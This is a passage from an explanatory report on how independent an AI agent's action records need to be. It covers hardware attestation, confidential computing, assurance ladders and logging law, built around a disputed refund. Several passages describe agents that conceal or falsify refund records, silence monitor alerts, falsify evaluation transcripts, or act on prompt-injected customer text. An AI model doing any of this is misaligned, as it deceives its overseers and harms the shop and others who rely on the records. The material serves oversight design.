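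The shop could get closer to complete mediation by keeping the payments password with a key service that releases it only to an attested copy of the approved monitor. Birkholz's early draft describes a similar arrangement for protecting an AI model, in which a manufacturer's service releases a decryption key only after the device passes attestation. If the monitor never reveals the password, every refund that uses it must pass through the approved code. This wouldn't cover refunds made from another account or with a second password, so the shop would also have to control who can create new accounts and passwords.

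### Tying an action to the machine's state

A machine can be in an approved state while someone swaps one action record for another. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, proposes tying the action record to the evidence of the machine's state. A program hashes the recorded outcome of an action, combines the hash with the verifier's nonce and passes the result to the TPM. The TPM includes this result in its quote, so one signature covers both the outcome and the software measurements. One of those measurements represents the AI model, so a reviewer could detect that the operator had used a different model from the one it declared.

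Sokolov tried four cases:

| What the verifier received | Result |
|---|---|
| Approved measurements and a fresh nonce | Accepted as "Attested" |
| A different measurement for the model | Marked "Contested" |
| An old quote in answer to a new challenge | Marked "Expired" |
| A changed outcome with a genuine quote | Rejected |

These tests show that the protocol can distinguish the four cases, but they provide little evidence about security on real hardware. Sokolov used an invented action record, a made-up measurement instead of one taken from a model, and software that imitates a TPM. The paper states these limits and calls the experiment a feasibility demonstration.

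Sokolov goes too far in claiming that the combined evidence lets a reviewer trace an output to an attested, authorised origin without relying on the operator's word for any step. The operator's software still writes the outcome, so for that part of the evidence the TPM signs whatever it is given. If the agent's shell can send requests to the TPM, the agent may even be able to obtain a quote for an outcome it made up. The design is much stronger when the measured software is a monitor that handled the refund itself and no other program can use the signing key.

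Another limit is that many models choose each word partly at random, so a reviewer who runs the same model on the same input may get a different answer. The quote can show that an operator tied this output to this machine state, but the reviewer cannot confirm the output by repeating the run.

### Protecting the monitor from the machine's administrator

A TPM helps show what started on a machine, but it doesn't keep the administrator from changing the monitor's memory afterwards. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent such changes. In cloud computing, a TEE is often a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor shields from the hypervisor and the host's operator. The processor can also sign evidence of what the virtual machine loaded.

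Giving every agent its own confidential virtual machine slows the agents and limits how many can run on a server. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured start-up time of about 18 seconds, and AMD's version allows only about 500 of these machines per server. In the paper's simulation of 10,000 agents over 12 hours, the median wait to be scheduled was 1.8 seconds, twice as long as with containers, and the slowest 1% waited at least 38 seconds, more than 22 times as long. Storage was also slower, with 273,000 small random reads per second compared with 380,000 in an ordinary virtual machine.

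Bodea and colleagues built Omega to avoid most of this overhead by running many agents in one confidential virtual machine. AMD's processors support several privilege levels inside such a machine. Omega's most basic security software runs at the highest level. At the next level, an orchestrator intercepts each agent's tool calls, checks them against a policy and writes a tamper-evident log. The agents and the language model run at the lowest level, and the hardware prevents them from accessing the memory of the levels above. Bodea and colleagues report that Omega matches the performance of deployments without this protection, and that messages between agents arrive more than ten times faster than when each agent has its own confidential virtual machine.

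Omega comes closer than AEGIS to protecting the recorder from everything else on the machine. Neither the cloud company nor an agent that took over everything at its own level could rewrite the orchestrator's memory. A user receives the log with each task's result and can request an attestation with a fresh nonce, so the shop could check which version of Omega its vendor had deployed.

The design does less well on size. Besides keeping records, the orchestrator schedules agents, loads models, passes messages and enforces policies, so it has much more code to examine than a simple recorder. Omega also relies on each component behaving as expected after it passes its check, and does not defend against a later compromise.

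### Software that changes after the check

Programs can load new code, and attackers can alter a running kernel, without restarting the machine. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a machine's state may change immediately after it produces evidence. Spina and colleagues respond by repeating the checks while the machine is running.

Their framework collects evidence about the hardware and firmware, the software that the operator installed, and what the machine is doing now. They recommend checking the last of these every 60 seconds by default, looking for changes to critical parts of the kernel, newly loaded code, unexpected programs and connections to unapproved addresses. The framework already includes hashes of an AI system's safety rules, so an operator could extend it to cover the monitor's alert settings. A change like the one that silenced OpenAI's alerts in October could then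 fail the next check, provided the setting was in a measured file and the agent couldn't update the approved hash.

The component that evaluates the evidence runs inside the protected environment or next to it, and sends out only a signed verdict. This keeps private data inside and avoids sending gigabytes of memory every minute, but outsiders have to accept the verdict without seeing the evidence, so it matters where the component runs. The framework allows it to run at a higher privilege level than the agent, as Omega's orchestrator does, or in a neighbouring container. If that container shares the agent's kernel, the kernel could interfere with the component that is evaluating it.

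Another component, the publisher, delivers the verdicts and might hide a failure. It cannot forge the signed evidence, and the framework sends results to a public log so that readers can compare them with what the publisher delivers. If no update arrives within twice the reporting interval, which is two minutes by default, the machine loses its trusted status. Confidential computing cannot prevent a cloud company from shutting the monitor down, but this time limit reduces what the company can gain by doing so. If only the monitor has the payments password, a shutdown also stops the refunds.

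Repeated checks might still miss an attacker who alters the kernel and restores it between checks. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that their basic kernel checks miss some ways of redirecting the kernel's functions, and they require operators to disclose this limitation. They also warn that measurements may not capture scripts that a program loads or generates while running, which is a particular problem for coding agents.

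Even perfect checks of the software might not catch a hijacked support agent. Hidden text in a customer's message could cause the model to request a second refund through the approved tool without changing any code or opening an unusual connection. The framework excludes such attacks from the scope of infrastructure attestation. An attested proxy would record both refunds correctly, but someone would still have to notice that the employee had asked for only one.

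### Physical access and the chip maker

TEEs offer much less protection against someone who can physically handle the server. Birkholz and colleagues note that possessing a device makes several attacks possible, so a verifier may accept only particular machines kept in a secure place. Bodea and colleagues exclude physical attacks from Omega's threat model, along with side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as timing. Spina and colleagues rely on the cloud company's building security to stop physical attacks. For side channels, they require up-to-date processor firmware but accept that unknown flaws will remain.

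These exclusions are reasonable if the vendor rents its servers from a large cloud company. The vendor's staff have no physical access to the machine, and the cloud company has little reason to risk its business over the shop's refunds. The exclusions are much less reasonable if the vendor runs the agent on servers in its own office, because the vendor then has both a motive to falsify the record and physical access to the machine. An attestation that only shows the chip is genuine would be the same in both cases. The shop could ask the verifier to accept only chips that an independent data centre has confirmed are on its premises.

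Attestation also depends on the company that made the chip. Anyone who stole the keys the maker uses to vouch for its chips could make false evidence look genuine. Sokolov concedes that hardware attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it". Spina and colleagues require operators to disclose this dependence but don't try to remove it. In some systems, the shop can check the evidence directly against the chip maker's public keys. In others, it also has to trust an online service run by the chip maker or the cloud company. An agent that runs its own model on a graphics processor may need both directly checkable evidence from the main processor and a service from the graphics chip's maker.

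A shop in a dispute with its vendor is better off depending on the chip maker, because the maker gains nothing from hiding a $40 refund. But all monitors that use the same chip share its flaws, so a shop that wants a second monitor would do better to run it on another maker's chip, in a different company's data centre.

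## How much independence do standards, laws and different uses require?

Running a second monitor on another maker's chip would cost far more than a $40 refund. Most people who rely on an agent's records can accept less protection, and several organisations have published scales for judging how much protection they have. The scales don't all measure the same thing, and some of these organisations sell products that their scales rate.

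### OVERT and self-attestation

OVERT is an open standard for proving that an AI system's controls, such as a spending limit, ran. Version 1.0 came out on 25 March 2026. According to Glacis' *An open receipt format for runtime assurance proof* (2026), version 1.1 followed on 11 June. Glacis wrote the first draft of the standard and sells software that produces OVERT receipts.

The standard has four "attestation assurance levels" (AALs). The table is based on Glacis' *The OVERT conformance ladder for AI conformity assessment*, where a notary is the component that signs the records.

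| Level | What the operator can offer | Who controls the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A statement of which controls it has | The operator |
| AAL-2 | Controls that run on live requests; signed records are optional | The operator |
| AAL-3 | A signed, chained receipt for each decision | The operator, which runs the notary |
| AAL-4 | The same receipts, checked by an independent assessor | A notary outside the operator's control |

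Glacis calls AAL-1 "self-attestation", but the standard's own summary, OVERT's *Observable Verification Evidence for Runtime Trust* (2026), requires whoever attests to be structurally independent of "the entity being governed" and states that "Self-attestation is not compliant." The name is Glacis's, since the summary only numbers the levels. Renaming AAL-1 wouldn't remove the conflict, because the operator also controls the notary at AAL-3.

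This can be read in two ways. The levels may simply describe evidence, including evidence too weak to comply. Or "the entity being governed" may mean the AI system rather than the company that runs it. An operator's notary would then count as independent of the agent, so AAL-3 would comply and AAL-1 would not. The summary doesn't make clear which reading is right. Under either one, a shop that suspects its vendor needs AAL-4, so a vendor's claim to follow OVERT is of little use to the shop unless it states the level.

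To its credit, Glacis rates its own product AAL-3. It also has three provisional patent applications on methods in the standard. Glacis promises in its *Intellectual Property Rights Policy* (2026) never to assert them against software that conforms to it.

Even an AAL-4 receipt supports only a narrow claim. Glacis's *AI attestation, explained* describes a receipt as a record that ties a control's decision, such as permit or deny, to a moment in time and contains hashes instead of the prompt and response. Glacis's sample receipt shows that 14 rules ran and none was triggered. A receipt like this could show that the vendor's spending check allowed the second refund, but not that the payments company paid it or that the shop's employee asked for it.

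### Scales based on the signing key

Waldrep's scale for Pipelock depends on where the signing key is kept: in the agent's process, in a separate process that the same operator runs, or with an outside organisation. Waldrep considers the agent's process good enough when only the team running the agent will read the receipts. He recommends a separate process when auditors, customers or regulators will read them, and an outside signer when a third party must be able to vouch for them. Pipelock reaches the middle position if the operator isolates it properly. The scale therefore favours Pipelock over products that sign inside the agent, but it also ranks Pipelock below outside signing, which Waldrep doesn't yet offer.

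A buyer who asks only about the key will overrate some recorders. A signing daemon, for example, would reach the middle position even though it signs whatever the harness reports. The buyer should therefore also ask what the signer observed.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) applies similar reasoning to software builds. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group whose members include companies that sell build services, maintains it. A build is a useful comparison because it can run almost any code, including code that tries to falsify the record of the build. SLSA's *Build* sets three levels above zero:

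- At level 1, a record of the build exists. It helps catch mistakes but is trivial to forge.
- At level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs the record, which exposes tampering after the build.
- At level 3, the platform also keeps its signing secrets away from the build's own steps and stops builds from influencing one another.

OWASP's *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a conference talk, offers a practical test for level 3, which a build system passes if an attacker who completely takes over a build job still can't produce a trusted attestation. The same test works for agents. A harness that holds its own signing key fails, while an isolated proxy passes for the traffic it handles. But SLSA protects the record from the build, not from whoever runs the platform, so an arrangement modelled on level 3 would not settle a dispute with a vendor that runs its own recorder.

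According to SLSA, level 2 is useful partly because forging a record at that level takes a deliberate attack, which deters people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired. This may also deter a vendor with a reputation to protect.

Microsoft's *AGT Conformance* sets three levels for software that enforces rules on agents, including Microsoft's own toolkit. The middle level requires that the key identifying an agent never leave the agent's process. This makes it harder for anyone else to impersonate the agent, but Waldrep's scale ranks the agent's process as the weakest place to keep a key that signs evidence. The top level, which Microsoft recommends when a regulator or business partner cannot trust the operator, puts the key in secure hardware. This prevents theft of the key but not false reports. Organisations claim a level by running Microsoft's tests themselves and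 sharing the results, so the claim is partly a self-report.

### Google's scale for claims that outsiders can disprove

*A Standard for Claiming Transparency and Falsifiability* (Laurie, Santoro and colleagues, 2026), a draft from Google, grades claims by how easily an outsider could show that they are false. A claim is highly falsifiable if an evaluator can readily devise tests to find counterexamples. The draft's Transparency Metadata Interchange Format (TMIF) lets a company list the threats to its system, its protection against each, and the evidence that outsiders can inspect. The company assigns each claim a level from 1 to 5, and an outside evaluator checks it.

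| Level | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|
| 1 | The finished program |
| 2 | The finished program, which they can also run |
| 3 | The source code |
| 4 | The source code, from which they can rebuild the same program |
| 5 | A mathematical proof of the program's security properties |

The authors all work at Google, which offers AI services that could make such claims. They wrote the draft mainly for privacy claims. It expires on 5 December 2026 unless they renew it.

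The idea suits recorders well. Suppose the vendor claims that its proxy records every refund that reaches it. At level 4, the shop's expert could search the source code for a rule that leaves some refunds out of the record, rebuild the program, and compare its hash with the one in a remote attestation. This would make it risky for the vendor to omit refunds, even though no other party operates the proxy. The check wouldn't reveal refunds that bypass the proxy.

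TMIF also handles self-assessment more sensibly than a ban would, by allowing a company to make a claim about itself as long as others have what they need to refute it.

The order of the levels is less convincing. Level 3 doesn't require the company to release a program that outsiders can run, so a level 3 system can be harder to test than a level 2 system. A system's overall TMIF score is the lowest level of any of its claims. In the draft's example, a system with one claim at level 4 and another at level 2 scores 2 overall.

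### The arrangements compared

The table assumes that the operator has set up each recorder properly and that the agent has no administrator rights. Leaving an action out counts as falsifying the record.

| Arrangement | Who could falsify the record alone | What it would catch | What remains unseen | Delay, privacy and work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code in the harness's process | The operator, or a hijacked agent with a shell | Many ordinary bugs; tool results the model invented | Retries inside a tool; what scripts do | Little delay or work; data stays with the operator |
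| Separate daemon that signs the harness's reports | The operator, or whoever controls the harness | The agent's edits to stored receipts | Anything the harness doesn't report | Little delay; needs its own user account |
| Isolated proxy run by the operator | The operator | Requests that the harness omits or misreports | Traffic on other routes; the agent's reasons | Every request passes through it; it may read customers' data; network rules need upkeep |
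| Operator's log with an outside witness | The operator, when it first writes an entry | Later edits and deletions | Actions that nobody logged | Little delay; the witness receives only fingerprints; someone has to run it |
| Record kept by the receiving service | The service | Requests missing from the operator's log, including retries | Actions on the agent's own machine; what the user asked for | No added delay if the log already exists; the owner needs access to it |
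| Hardened, attested monitor run by another party | Whoever approves its software, the verifier, or the chip maker | False entries by the operator or the monitor's administrators | Actions that bypass it; what the user meant | Each request may wait for it; another company may handle customers' data; the most work |

In every arrangement, including the last, at least one party can falsify the record alone. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2025), an industry group, calls the verifier the ultimate arbiter of whether a protected system is genuine and secure. It compares a compromised verifier to a compromised certificate authority, one of the organisations that vouch for websites' identities. A shop that pays for an attested monitor should therefore find out who runs the verifier.

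Delay is rarely the deciding factor. Zhou's check before each tool call took about 85 milliseconds, which matters little when a model takes several seconds to reply. The loss of privacy and the upkeep are harder to accept. A proxy must be able to read a customer's request to check the amount of a refund, so if another company runs the proxy, that company can read the request too.

### Is a single ladder sound?

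A ladder of levels is convenient because a buyer can write "AAL-4" into a contract without studying the vendor's software. A minimum level also prevents the vendor from offering a hash chain in place of an independent signer.

But a higher position on the ladder doesn't always mean better evidence, because a more independent record may cover less. A bank's record is independent of the vendor but doesn't include the agent's instructions, which may all be in the harness log that the vendor controls. Coverage can also vary with a product's settings. According to Glama, a directory of tools for agents, Pipelock checks only the hostname and web address of some encrypted connections unless the operator lets it decrypt them. Without decryption, its signature is just as independent, but the record is much less informative.

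The shop's earlier calculation, which started from a 2% chance of a hidden second refund, shows how much this can matter. Suppose the inside recorder misses 1% of refunds caused by an ordinary bug, but a misbehaving agent would suppress the records of 90% of the refunds it causes. Nobody involved can influence the outside recorder, but it covers only half of all refunds because the rest take another route. Each cell gives the chance of a hidden second refund when the record shows none.

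| What the shop suspects | Inside recorder | Outside recorder |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary bug | 0.02% | 1.0% |
| Deliberate concealment | 1.8% | 1.0% |

The inside recorder is far better for finding a bug, but the independent, outside recorder is better if the shop suspects concealment. These numbers are invented, but the ranking would reverse between these two uses whenever the outside recorder has large gaps and the inside one is easy to suppress.

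A ladder of independence levels does work for one specific claim and one suspect. If the claim is that the agent issued exactly one refund and the suspect is the vendor, the payments company's list is clearly stronger evidence than the harness log. TMIF comes closest to this approach because it grades each claim against a named threat, although its overall score leaves out that detail. OVERT's levels would be more useful if every certificate also listed the actions the receipts cover.

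### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's logging rules do not require an independent recorder. *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help identify risks and allow monitoring of the system once it is in use. *Article 19* requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, to keep the logs for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control". appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* covers the similar six-month duty on organisations that use the systems.

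A recorder inside or outside the harness could satisfy both articles. The European Commission's *Article 12* doesn't mention signatures or separate custody, and it doesn't require tamper-evident logging, although Microsoft's conformance page labels it "tamper-evident logging". The article prescribes specific log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces from a distance. Their logs must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results.

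These duties are not yet in force. An amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and, as the National Law Review reports, postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include AI used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, so the logging duties would probably not apply to it.

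*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that ordinary logs also fall short of Article 12 because they record inputs, outputs and tool calls but miss failures in how people and AI systems work together, such as unclear delegation or a reviewer who doesn't really review. Independence would not fix this, because an outside company could keep a perfect log of the shop's two refunds and still have no record of whether the manager who approved the second had read the request.

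### Illinois's audits and AIUC-1's logs

An Illinois law requires independent audits of AI developers, but it doesn't require independent records of what agents do. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), these developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor assesses whether the developer complies with the law and has adequate internal controls, so a developer could pass without anyone checking the records of individual agent actions, such as refunds.

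The law's definition of independence could still be useful elsewhere. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law, reports that the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer except its fee, which cannot depend on the result. A shop could demand the same of a company that stores its vendor's logs. The fee is still a weakness because, according to a NIST presentation, an outside certifier has a financial interest in the assessment even though it has no interest in the deal between buyer and seller.

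AIUC-1, a voluntary standard for AI agents, has logging requirements similar to the EU's. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for agents, created it. Requirement E015, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, requires logs of an AI system's processes, actions and outputs to support investigations and audits, with a check every 12 months. Typical evidence is a screenshot of the logging code or its settings, which can show what the code should record but not that it recorded a particular action. AIUC-1's *Accountability*, a summary page, also mentions tamper-evident storage. Neither description requires a recorder outside the operator's control.

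### A method for choosing

Since neither the EU's logging rules nor AIUC-1 settles how independent a recorder should be, an organisation has to decide for itself. It can do so in three steps:

1. Name the relying party, and the claim it needs to check.
2. Name everyone who might want a false record of that claim, including the agent.
3. Choose the cheapest arrangement that covers the action and that none of them can falsify alone.

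The method is practical because it covers only what a party could do alone. Ruling out every possible conspiracy would be endless, and a conspiracy needs a partner willing to take the risk. The cost should also be in proportion to the harm. If every suitable arrangement costs more than the dispute is worth, the relying party is better off accepting some doubt.

**Debugging.** The shop's developer, who is the relying party, wants to know why a refund failed. Nobody gains from a false record, so a recorder inside the harness is enough. It is also the best choice because it captures the harness's own decisions. If the failure involves a silent retry, the developer also needs the payments company's list, for coverage rather than independence. If the agent has a shell and may have followed hidden instructions, it is a suspect, and the recorder should move to an isolated process.

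Suppose a government institute runs a capability evaluation to test whether a model can break into computer systems. The agent may have an incentive to falsify the record in order to pass, as OpenAI's agents had in July. The developer may want a low score if a high one would delay the model's release, or a high score to advertise the model's skill. The institute should therefore run the harness itself and keep the logs where neither the agent nor the developer can write to them. A separate recorder should capture the effects on the target machines, so that a false transcript would conflict with its record.

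The institute could also want a striking result. If outsiders will rely on the score, the developer can keep its own log of the text sent to and from the model, so the institute would risk being caught if it invented a reply. Both the developer's log and the institute's would need protection, because they contain test questions that future models should not learn. If the developer is only testing its own model for internal use, the main concern is tampering by the agent, and a recorder that the developer runs and isolates from the agent is usually enough.

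**A disputed refund.** The shop and its vendor disagree about the second $40, and a court may have to rely on the record. The vendor would like the log to show that the shop's employee asked for both refunds, while the shop would like it to show only one request. The payments company might want to hide its own fault. Because all three may have a reason to falsify their records, no single party's record can settle the whole dispute.

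The shop can easily check whether two refunds went out if it can get the payments company's list directly, and it can confirm the total against the bank's record. For agents that make many payments, IETF's *Cedulon* (2026), an Internet-Draft, compares the agent's receipts with the payment network's record in both directions, to find payments without receipts and receipts without payments. It treats a clean result as unconditional only if the checker stated the period under audit and obtained the network's signing key separately. A vendor that supplied the key could also supply a false list that the key would make look genuine.

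The employee's instruction needs protection from tampering by either the shop or the vendor. The cheapest way is to send a fingerprint of each instruction to an outside witness when the employee gives it, so that neither side can rewrite it undetected after a dispute begins. A court could check either side's copy against the fingerprint.

The shop can check whether the payments company was at fault by comparing the keys that prevent duplicate payments. If the vendor's proxy and the payments company both recorded the same key for the two refunds, the company probably paid one request twice. If both recorded a different key for each refund, the fault more likely lies with the vendor's software or the agent. If the proxy's record of the keys doesn't match the company's, one of them is wrong, and the shop may have to decide whether to investigate further over $40.
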